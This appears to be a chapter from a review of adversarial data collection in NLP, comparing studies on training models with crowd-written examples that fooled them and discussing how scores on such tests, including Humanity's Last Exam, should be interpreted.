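Kaushik and colleagues dealt with the second problem by randomly assigning writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a similar transformer), and the third wrote without a model. In all, 741 people wrote questions. Each passage was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned 75 cents for writing five questions about a passage, and those in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

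The researchers also matched the training sets passage by passage. Suppose that three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT. The passage then contributed three questions to each of these sets:

- The "fooled" set received the three questions that had fooled BERT.
- The "random" set received three of the same five questions, chosen at random.
- The standard set received three questions, chosen at random, by people who had written about the passage without a model.

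Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The researchers made three more sets of about 14,600 questions in the same way for ELECTRA.

Comparing the random set with the standard set isolates the effect of asking and paying people to fool a model. The same people wrote the fooled and random sets under the same instructions, so comparing those two isolates the effect of keeping only the successes. But the fooled and random sets overlap heavily. The BERT training sets average about 3.3 questions per passage out of a possible five, so roughly two thirds of the random set must also have fooled BERT. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones would probably have shown larger differences.

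The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on each of the BERT sets. The last row averages the published scores on 12 datasets from other projects.

| Test questions | Trained on fooled | Trained on random | Trained on standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Questions written without a model | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| *Beat the AI*, against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
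| *Beat the AI*, against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Adversarial training gave RoBERTa a clear advantage on adversarial questions, including those from *Beat the AI*, which other people had written for another project. On the 12 outside datasets, RoBERTa scored higher after training on standard data than on the fooled set in 11 cases, and higher than on the random set in nine. The one large exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 38.1 after training on the random set and 24.4 after training on the standard set. DROP's writers had also worked against a live model, so this result fits the pattern of adversarial training helping on adversarial questions.

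BERT lost more from adversarial training than RoBERTa did. BERT averaged 23.4 across the 12 datasets when trained on the fooled set, 30.2 when trained on the random set and 33.2 when trained on the standard set. ELECTRA did not improve on the *Beat the AI* questions when trained on the data written against it.

Comparison with the random set shows that most of the loss came from discarding the questions that the model answered correctly. This accounted for 4.6 of the 5.9 points that RoBERTa lost between standard and fooled data, and asking people to write adversarially accounted for only 1.3. For BERT, about 7 of 10 points came from discarding these questions. Discarding them also brought almost no benefit on adversarial tests, where the fooled and random sets gave similar scores. A developer who collects adversarial data should therefore keep them.

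The failed attacks probably helped because they kept the training data closer to ordinary questions. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus had a reason to avoid those topics. In development sets of about 1,130 questions each, 148 in the standard set began with "when", compared with 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set.

Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to the 23,100 questions used to train the original models. As in *Beat the AI*, training on a mixture rather than on difficult questions alone largely preserved performance on the original source. RoBERTa scored 72.6 on further questions from that source with the fooled set added and 73.5 without it. But its average on the 12 outside datasets fell from 46.6 to 42.2, compared with 47.0 with the random set added and 47.7 with the standard set. The stable SQuAD scores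 in *Beat the AI* are therefore less reassuring than they seemed, because a model can keep its score on the original source while getting worse elsewhere.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The randomised study collected its data in one round, with fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace and colleagues suggested that the benefits might appear only after many rounds, once writers had used up the easy attacks and needed new ones. Running a large collection for years was impractical, so they limited the task to ten passages from books on Project Gutenberg and ran 20 rounds.

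The task was NLI with two labels, entailed or not entailed. The starting model was a RoBERTa-large that had already trained on SNLI, MNLI and an NLI version of FEVER. Separate groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about the passages under three conditions:

- Writers in the standard condition saw no model.
- Writers in the static condition saw the starting model in every round.
- Writers in the dynamic condition saw a model that the researchers retrained after each round on all the dynamic data so far.

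Each condition produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers discarded any without strong agreement. This left 7,684 standard, 7,102 static and 6,911 dynamic examples. The adversarial sets included failed attacks, so they resemble the previous study's random sets more than its sets of examples that fooled the model.

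In the last round, for example, a writer without a model wrote of a biographical passage on Michael Faraday that his mother was named Margaret. A writer facing the updated model wrote that Faraday "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires the reader to count relatives. On average, dynamic hypotheses were longer (12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for standard ones), had more complex syntax and used a slightly larger vocabulary. They also contained fewer shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled 69.7% of the dynamic examples correctly, compared with 75.4% of the standard ones.

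For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages without using a model. They aimed for difficult examples that covered many kinds of inference. Crowdworkers then labelled the examples, and the team removed 21 for which too few workers chose the intended label. Individual workers were right 93.2% of the time on the rest.

Standard data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but its benefits soon levelled off, while adversarial data kept improving accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies a score of about 79% for the standard model. The model trained on static data scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

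Some of the advantage of dynamic data was specific to the kind of model the writers had attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a different transformer, it scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. Dynamic data reduced ALBERT's errors by about 16%, compared with 26% for RoBERTa.

A dynamic example cost about twice as much as a standard one. Wallace and colleagues still consider dynamic data better value, because more standard examples barely improved accuracy once it had levelled off. A developer who could afford only a few rounds would have done better with standard data.

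### Whether the two studies conflict

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial data usually made models perform worse on non-adversarial tests, but Wallace and colleagues found that it eventually improved performance on a test written without a model. The two studies differ in most of the ways that could explain their conflicting results.

| | Randomised study | 20-round study |
|---|---|---|
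| Task | Extractive question answering | NLI with two labels |
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Passages in training | About 3,400 (BERT sets) | 10 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Main test without a model | 12 datasets from other projects | Expert examples on the same ten passages |

Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on HANS and on the part of the MNLI test set that comes from text sources absent from MNLI's training data. The three kinds of training data gave scores comparable to each other and to those of the starting model, which was trained on none of them. Twenty rounds of adversarial data therefore improved inference about ten familiar passages but not about other text. Kaushik and colleagues also found that adversarial data brought no general robustness, but they found a loss on most outside datasets, which Wallace and colleagues did not.

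The two studies' results conflict on new examples of the same kind as the training data. In the randomised study, RoBERTa did best on ordinary questions after training on ordinary questions, but in the 20-round study, adversarial data eventually gave better results than standard data. The amount of data per passage may explain the difference. Adversarial examples vary more, so a model may need many of them to learn anything general, while a few ordinary examples cover the common cases. Standard data also gave better results in the first four rounds of the 20-round study, which fits this explanation.

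Repeated retraining can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the static data also outperformed those trained on standard data after 20 rounds. The writers of the static data attacked an unchanging model, as did those in the randomised study.

The test sets may also have contributed. The experts deliberately wrote challenging examples, and five of the eight were recruits who had published on NLI and spurious correlations. Their test may therefore resemble adversarial data more than ordinary crowdworkers' questions do, even though they wrote it without a model. Wallace and colleagues found the same trend on a validation set that pooled examples from all three conditions, but about two thirds of that set came from people writing against a model.

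Developers usually need a system that works on text it has never seen, and neither study shows an advantage for adversarial data on such text. Twenty rounds on thousands of passages might produce broader gains, as Wallace and colleagues hope. But 700 examples for each of 3,400 passages comes to about 2.4 million examples, which would cost about $2.4 million at roughly a dollar each, the price of an Adversarial NLI example.

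### A proof that progress can stall

Even with unlimited money, further rounds might not help. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied an idealised version of the process. They assume a fixed distribution of inputs that matter, and that some classifier available to the developers labels all of them correctly. In each round, the developers train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε. Writers then find all the inputs that the model gets wrong, and the organisers mix these with the earlier data. At the end, a majority vote of all the models decides the label for each input.

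If ε is zero, three rounds are enough for a majority vote of the models to make no errors. Each new model is right about all the data so far, including every input that an earlier model got wrong. At most one of the three models is therefore wrong about any given input, and the other two outvote it.

Real models make some errors on their training data, so ε is above zero. Three rounds then reduce the vote's error to order ε². A short calculation shows why in the simple case where the initial data already has the distribution that matters. The three models are labeled A, B and C.

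Model A has an error rate of at most ε. Half of model B's data is the initial data and half is A's errors. Since B is wrong on at most ε of the whole mixture, it can be wrong on at most 2ε of either half. Model C's data has three equal parts (the initial data, A's errors and B's errors), so C can be wrong on at most 3ε of any part. The probabilities that two models are wrong about the same input are therefore limited as follows:

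P(A and B wrong) ≤ ε · 2ε = 2ε²

P(A and C wrong) ≤ ε · 3ε = 3ε²

P(B and C wrong) ≤ 2ε · 3ε = 6ε²

The vote fails only if at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum, 11ε². If ε is 1%, the vote errs on at most 0.11% of inputs. If ε is above 1/11, or about 9%, this calculation does not guarantee any improvement.

Shirali and colleagues then prove that additional rounds cannot guarantee an error below the order of ε². For any number of rounds from three upwards, and any weighting of the data and votes, the vote's error is at least ε²/8 in some case. This is because models can forget earlier corrections. When the data are mixed equally, each earlier set of errors makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the data after t rounds of attack, so a model can stay within its overall error limit while being wrong on up to (t + 1)ε of any one set. If ε is 5%, a model trained after 19 rounds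 of attack could fail on an entire earlier set.

The proof concerns the worst case and does not show that every series of rounds will stall. The floor it guarantees is also very low. If ε is 1%, ε²/8 is about 0.001%, which is too small to measure on any test set in use. To see whether stalling happens in less contrived cases, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept only the examples a base model had classified correctly, so that a perfect classifier was known to exist. They then trained a series of models, each time giving more weight to the examples earlier models got wrong. In 100 simulations on the photographs and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. The simulations only reweighted existing examples, so they do not test what happens when people write new ones.

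The gains that Wallace and colleagues saw after the third round are consistent with the theorem, which allows good outcomes as well as bad ones. Their procedure also differed from the idealised one, because they retrained a single model on all the accumulated data instead of taking a vote among a series of models, and their writers found only some of the model's errors. They stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data had begun to level off.

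Wrong labels make the theoretical outlook worse. Suppose a share δ of inputs has random labels, and δ is larger than ε. No model can learn those labels, so writers keep finding "errors" in those inputs. Shirali and colleagues prove that such inputs then make up a substantial share of the benchmark for a number of rounds that depends on δ/ε. This is a practical danger, since about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI failed verification.

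Shirali and colleagues also found a design with a better guarantee. The organisers run the three-round process three times, with each new run starting from data that includes the errors of the previous runs' votes. They then combine the three results with another vote. This reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it requires nine rounds of training and the management of several linked collections.

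### Training studies from 2026

Recent work on adversarial training often uses programs instead of people to generate the data. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) compares fine-tuning on clean data with fine-tuning on perturbed (deliberately altered) data. The perturbed data made language models for programming more robust but slightly worse on clean tasks. The dialogue safety study had found a similar trade-off with human-written attacks.

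Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, automated the whole cycle for NLI. A large language model writes hypotheses, and the program keeps those that RoBERTa-base gets wrong, provided three other models all agree with the intended label. The program groups these failures by similarity and learns which groups are most useful for retraining. It receives a reward for improvement on validation data and a penalty if the model gets worse on the original data. The randomised study showed that a successful attack is not necessarily a useful training example, and selecting among the failures addresses this weakness.

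Kazoom and colleagues report that RoBERTa-base's scores rose from 88.48% to 92.60% on SNLI, from 75.04% to 80.95% on Adversarial NLI and from 54.67% to 71.99% on MNLI. The starting scores are hard to reconcile with earlier results. Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa scored about 86% on MNLI after training on Adversarial NLI alone, so the 17-point gain on MNLI starts from an unusually weak baseline. Nie and colleagues' model also scored only 44% to 74% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI after training on all of them, so the 75.04% for the smaller RoBERTa-base probably comes from a different test.

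Both 2026 studies concern automated attacks, so they do not show whether human-written examples would help current language models. Kazoom and colleagues present the lack of human annotation as an advantage because it makes the method cheap to repeat. But without human annotators, an error shared by all three checking models would enter the training data as a correct label.

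## What an adversarial test score measures

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 100 of their errors are on the same questions. On a test built from the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. On a test built from B's errors, the scores are reversed. The two models are equally accurate on the original questions, so the gap on either test comes only from whose errors the tester collected. The test sets of Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI* consist entirely of successful attacks, so their scores also depend on which models were attacked.

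In general, a model's score on A's errors is

score = 1 − P(model wrong | A wrong)

The score therefore depends on both how many errors the model makes and how much they overlap with A's. The table adds two models. C makes half as many errors as A, all on questions that A also got wrong. D makes more errors than A, but they are unrelated to A's.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Errors in common with A | Score on A's 200 errors |
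|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B | 80% | 100 | 50% |
| C | 90% | 100 | 50% |
| D | 70% | 60 | 70% |

The worst of the four models, D, gets the highest score, and the best, C, only ties with B. Combining the questions A got wrong with those B got wrong gives a 300-question test on which both score 33%. This test is fair to A and B, but D would still score 70% on it if its errors were unrelated to B's as well as A's.

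### Bowman and Dahl's objection

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that adversarial collection guarantees low scores without measuring the intended ability. They agree with its supporters that ordinary benchmarks are broken. The researchers who built SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, had to leave out most of the submitted datasets because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. Models soon caught up on the remaining tasks, although experts could still easily find inputs the models got wrong.

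Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

- A good score should imply robust performance on the task, within the kind of text the benchmark covers.
- The labels should be accurate and unambiguous.
- The test should be large and difficult enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
- The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them.

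They argue that adversarial collection does little to meet these criteria. It can work against the first one, because it removes whatever the target model already handles well. For example, if the target understands negation, few examples with negation will get into the test, and a new model that ignores "not" will lose almost no points. Developers can also raise their scores by making models that are "different without being better", like D in the table. One way would be to pretrain a model only on text the target had not seen, so that the two would make different mistakes.

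Adversarial data is more likely to meet the third criterion, the ability to detect small differences between models. Going from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the smaller gain takes about 100 times as much test data. The factor is closer to 12 after accounting for the smaller random variation of scores near 100%, but easy tests still have to be very large. They estimate that an NLI test with 500,000 examples and ten labels for each would cost more than $1 million. Using difficult examples is a cheaper way to tell good models apart, provided that the examples aren't selected based on one model's errors.

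Bowman and Dahl object to fixed test sets made of one model's failures, not to adversarial writing in general. They speak well of the 2017 shared task and of contrast sets, because both let experts fill gaps in data that crowdworkers had written. (They are warier of tests written entirely by experts, which tend to concentrate on phenomena that researchers already study.) They also accept adversarial competitions, in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. Shirali and colleagues credit Bowman and Dahl's discussion with inspiring the theory of dynamic benchmarks.

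### The defence of adversarial collection

In their case for Dynabench, published the same year, Kiela and colleagues argue that a model's average performance is much less interesting than its worst-case performance, because systems in critical uses have to cope with whatever people do to them.

This is a good reason to look for failures, but it doesn't make a score on a set of failures informative. Any model that makes at least one mistake has a worst-case accuracy of 0%, so the worst case can't distinguish a model that fails constantly from one that fails once in a million inputs. The effort people need to find a failure does distinguish them, and Dynabench's validated error rate is a measure of this kind. Kiela and colleagues are close to Bowman and Dahl here, whose competitions would also measure how easily people can defeat each system. They disagree about what to do with the successful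 attacks, and whether a score on them is worth reporting.

Attacking two architectures together, as in Dynabench's fourth NLI round, is like pooling the errors of models A and B. It makes the test fairer to the models attacked, but an unrelated model may still have an advantage.

### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

GPT-3 scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI, and Kiela and colleagues took this as evidence that models were still far from human performance. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, rejects such inferences. The model that the examples were chosen to defeat scores zero by design, and similar models should also do very badly whatever their ability, so he concludes that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of what a model can do. For example, he criticises a paper that cited the Adversarial NLI results to claim that language models ignore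 negation. The paper did not mention that people had chosen the examples to defeat a model.

Bowman calls this underclaiming, meaning that researchers describe systems as less capable than they are. Researchers also underclaim when they rely on old results. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* described a program that added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages. The best model in that 2017 study had an F1 of 39 on the altered passages, while XLNet-Base, from 2019, scored 69. But researchers kept citing the 2017 failures as if they applied to current models. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models, and none had tested a model released after the summer of 2019.

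Bowman gives two reasons why this matters. Companies that can see their systems working will stop listening to researchers who say the systems don't understand language, and may then ignore accurate warnings about bias too. Society also needs a realistic picture of current systems to prepare for more capable ones. He does not think exaggerated claims of success are less harmful.

A high score on an adversarial test is informative. If people have verified the labels and a new model gets 95% of the examples right, it can handle nearly all the inputs that defeated the model they were written to fool. A low score is harder to interpret, and can fairly be called "meaningless", because it may reflect weak ability, similarity to that earlier model or disputed labels. Bowman treats comparing models with one another as a largely separate question.

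### Tests filtered by 18 different models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of target affects such comparisons. They used a program to remove the easy examples from four existing test sets, using each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the target.

The program, a version of an algorithm called AFLite, uses a partly fine-tuned adversary to turn every example into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training examples and uses them to predict the labels of the test examples. If enough classifiers get a test example right, the program removes it as too easy. It repeats this until a round removes few examples. Phang and colleagues separately fine-tuned all 18 models in full and tested each on every filtered set.

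Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI data. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores fell less on two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, where most models stayed far above chance.

The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. It was most distorted on MNLI and SNLI, where the 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were only about 0.6 points apart on average. If a filtered set had 1,000 examples, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could change the order. On the common-sense questions, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the adversary.

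A model usually fell several places in the ranking on a test that the same pretrained model had filtered as the adversary, and no model ever rose, a pattern that chance does not explain. The only models that did not fall were the weakest, which were already at or near the bottom.

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on two human-written datasets, Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA (the questions from *Beat the AI*). They fine-tuned the models only on ordinary data. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at about chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had tried to fool, scored well below chance. A lack of ability would normally lower a model's score to chance but not below it, so the additional drop probably results from selection.

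They draw no strong conclusions from the human-written data because only two of their models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as targets. The unstable rankings may also be partly specific to filtering. A filter can only pick from examples already in a dataset, whereas a writer can introduce constructions the dataset lacks. Human-written tests could therefore separate models better than filtered ones. Testing this would require several collections written against different strong models.

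### Items on which people disagree

An accurate model's apparent errors include a disproportionate number of items that are mislabeled or on which careful people disagree. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some pedants and officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich, so a careful person could give either answer. Bowman and Dahl cite one study that found 20% of the examples in several entailment datasets to be significantly ambiguous.

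Suppose a test has 900 clear items and 100 disputed ones, on which readers split 60 to 40 and the majority's answer is the label. A model gets 98% of the clear items right and agrees with the majority on 60 of the disputed ones. It makes 18 errors on clear items and 40 on disputed items, so the disputed items make up 10% of the test but 69% of the model's errors. A person who answers every clear item correctly and agrees with the majority on 60% of the disputed ones would score 96% on the original test but about 72% on a test made of the model's errors.

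Bowman gives an extreme example: a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority, and would score 0% on a test made up of only those items.

Phang and colleagues found this concentration in real data. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the datasets included an item if at least three agreed. Average agreement on the items that survived filtering was lower when the adversary was stronger. Agreement was consistently high on the items the program removed in its first pass. The researchers could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

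Checking by other people removes some disputed items, but not all. If 60% of people would choose the writer's label, the chance that an item passes Adversarial NLI's check by two or three verifiers is

0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.65

About two thirds of such items would therefore get through, and a model that gives the other defensible answer would be marked wrong.

Test designers can collect more labels and discard the disputed items, although this also discards a real feature of language. They can also ask models to predict what share of people will choose each answer, or accept every answer that trustworthy annotators support. Bowman and Dahl also suggest multiple-choice questions with one debatable option and others that are plainly wrong, so that a sound model should clearly choose the debatable one.

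### AdvScore

None of these checks shows that a question is easier for people than for models. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvScore, a measure that tests this directly and requires people and models to answer the same questions.

AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each question at the same time. The probability that test-taker i answers question j correctly is

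p = σ(γ_j · (β_i − θ_j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here β_i is the test-taker's skill, θ_j is the question's difficulty and γ_j is its discrimination, which determines how much skill matters. If skill equals difficulty, p is 50%. If skill exceeds difficulty by 1, p is 73% when γ_j is 1 and 95% when it is 3. When γ_j is 0, as it might be for a question too ambiguous for skill to help, p is 50% for everyone.

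The score of a question is

AdvScore_j = μ_j / (1 + δ_j) · (1 + κ_j)

- μ_j is the margin. Sung and colleagues take the people with above-average skill and the models with above-average skill, and subtract the models' estimated probability of a correct answer from the people's.
- δ_j is a penalty for disagreement, equal to the average spread in the estimated probabilities for the most skilled people.
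- κ_j is a bonus for questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. With this model of the answers, its definition simplifies to 1 − e^(−γ_j) when γ_j is positive.

A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions. It is positive if the questions favour people and negative if they favour models.

Sung and colleagues used the measure on their new dataset, AdvQA, and on three earlier ones. For AdvQA, five expert writers from the trivia community wrote 399 questions while seeing several models' answers. Editors and players then removed faulty questions, leaving 182. One question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", but GPT-4 answered "Russia".

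The earlier datasets were TrickMe, FM2 and Bamboogle. TrickMe consists of the quiz questions from *Trick Me If You Can*, and FM2 consists of the claims that players wrote in the game Fool Me Twice. Bamboogle consists of questions that combine two facts, such as one asking for the capital of the second-largest US state.

| Dataset | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Bonus (κ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
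| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Models beat people on Bamboogle and, by a smaller margin, on FM2, although both sets were designed to be difficult for models. TrickMe had the highest score when Sung and colleagues included only models available in 2020, but its score fell sharply as they added newer ones. Models may have improved at the task, or similar questions may have entered their training data.

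The results also depend on which people answered the questions. AdvQA's human answers came from eight teams of trivia experts and 165 crowdworkers, while Bamboogle's came only from crowdworkers. Part of the gap between 0.31 and −0.21 may therefore reflect the experts' knowledge. All ten models were from 2024 or earlier, so the 0.31 may not hold for current systems.

The penalty for disagreement is weak. The average spread between probabilities can't exceed 0.5, so the penalty never removes more than a third of the margin. It also does little to detect ambiguity, because a question with γ_j near 0 gives every expert the same probability and so has no spread. Such a question scores close to zero only because its margin is close to zero. For questions that favour models, disagreement raises the score, since dividing a negative margin by a larger number brings it closer to zero. Human editing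 probably improved AdvQA more than the formula could. Even so, one remaining question asks for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, where the sky has several colours.

### Questions that favour people or machines

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) used adversarial writing to study when people trust an AI teammate. They needed questions on which each side could help the other, so writers prepared themed sets aimed at known weaknesses of AI systems or of people, such as wordplay, cultural references and reasoning about time. In two tournaments, 23 experienced quiz players formed teams with 16 AI agents that ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

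In one part of each game, a team answered a question, saw the answers of two agents, and then gave a final answer. The researchers sorted these questions by how accurately the team and the agents each answered alone.

| Category | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Harder for people, by more than 20 percentage points | 45% |
| Balanced | 26% |
| Hard for both, with each side below 40% | 18% |
| Harder for AI, by more than 20 percentage points | 11% |

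People's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an agent picked at random. After seeing the agents' answers, the teams were right 81.7% of the time, so people and agents complemented each other. But even writers who knew AI systems' weaknesses wrote four times as many questions that favoured the machines as favoured people.

The writers were also trying to make their questions difficult for people, so this result doesn't mean that most of their attacks failed. The teams' first answers didn't count towards their points, so players who expected help may not have tried their hardest. Still, the result shows why test designers need to try finished questions on people, because a question written to favour people may not do so.

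### Comparisons that an adversarial test supports

A test made of one model's failures can't show that this model, the target, is worse than another. Researchers can use the test to compare two other models, but a difference in their scores may reflect their similarity to the target rather than their ability. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the target's score. One model's lead over another is more convincing if it holds on tests written against several unrelated targets.

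Two models can be compared fairly if each takes a test made from the other's errors. When both tests come from the same pool of examples, the rule for conditional probabilities gives

P(B wrong | A wrong) / P(A wrong | B wrong) = P(B wrong) / P(A wrong)

A and B each fail on half of the other's errors, so their error rates are equal. C fails on half of A's errors, while A fails on all of C's, so C's error rate is half of A's. This comparison works for filtered data if the models share some errors. It is only a rough guide for human-written data, because writers adapt what they write to the model they are attacking.

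A set of verified failures exaggerates the gap between people and models. Verification keeps examples on which people agree, so the set contains questions that the target model got wrong and people got right. This lowers the model's score and raises people's scores. Testing people and models that had no part in choosing the questions gives a fairer comparison, though models related to the target will still be at a disadvantage.

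To compare how easily people can defeat two systems, organisers can randomly assign writers to attack one or the other, give them the same texts and time, and count every attempt, including failures. If 500 attempts on each system produced verified error rates of 10% and 15%, the difference of 5 points would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. The uncertainty would actually be larger, because attempts by the same writer tend to resemble one another. Recruiting more writers would therefore reduce it more than asking the same few for more examples.

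## Expert questions filtered against several frontier models

A test made from several models' failures depends less on the quirks of any one model. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI applied this idea to specialists' questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in January 2025. They kept only questions that a panel of frontier models (the most capable at the time) failed to answer correctly. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted a harder test because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular set of academic multiple-choice questions.

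### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm, using recent research on its medieval pronunciation.

Each question went through four steps:

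1. The writer submitted the question with a short, unambiguous answer and a detailed solution. The answer had to be hard to find by searching the web.
2. The platform put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had no image, it also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question had to defeat every model, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.
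3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field graded the question and suggested improvements.
4. The organisers and reviewers they had trained made the final choice from the best-rated questions.

If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices. Contributors therefore wrote with models in the loop, although nobody retrained the models. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

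The platform logged over 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000 questions, or 19%, which then went to reviewers. The public test now has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others private.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

| Date | Model | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | HLE |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | HLE |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | Text-only part |
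| January 2026 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | HLE |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | HLE |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | HLE |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | Text-only part |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% | HLE-Diamond |

The January 2026 scores come from an article by the University of Sydney (2026), and the February score comes from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so they were off by only a few months.

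The rows are not fully comparable. The text-only part has 2,158 questions, according to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning. HLE-Diamond is a refined subset of 1,000 questions that the organisers introduced in September 2026. If refining removed faulty questions, that alone would have raised scores, so not all of the rise from 61.4% to 80.2% is progress. Phan and colleagues also found that models could answer some questions only with web search, and they removed those whose answers were easy to find. Scores with search are therefore not comparable to scores without it.

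The first scores were low partly by design, since GPT-4o and o1 were among the models used to filter the questions. Their scores were above zero because a model's answers vary between attempts. But the questions were also hard for Grok 2, which was not used to filter them and scored only 3.0%.

Phan and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in each answer. The typical gap between o1's stated confidence and its accuracy was 83 percentage points, and the researchers took such gaps as a sign that models fail to recognise their limits. Selecting questions that models got wrong exaggerates the problem. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. On a test made of only the 100 questions it got wrong, it would show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. Selection can't fully explain the gaps, because DeepSeek-R1 was not on the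 panel and its gap was still 73 points.

### Audits of the answer key

As in Adversarial NLI, keeping only the questions that models appear to get wrong raises the share with wrong official answers, and using stronger models raises it further. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all 3,500 passed the filter, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The reviewers could have caught these mistakes, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

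In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

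One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of its atoms, each lasting about a millisecond, and expect it to be a solid at room temperature. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, the forum commenter Metacelsus cites the question as evidence that writers were aiming for "gotchas" instead of depth. The filter and the prizes encouraged this, because a trick question that defeats the models is easier to write than a deep one.

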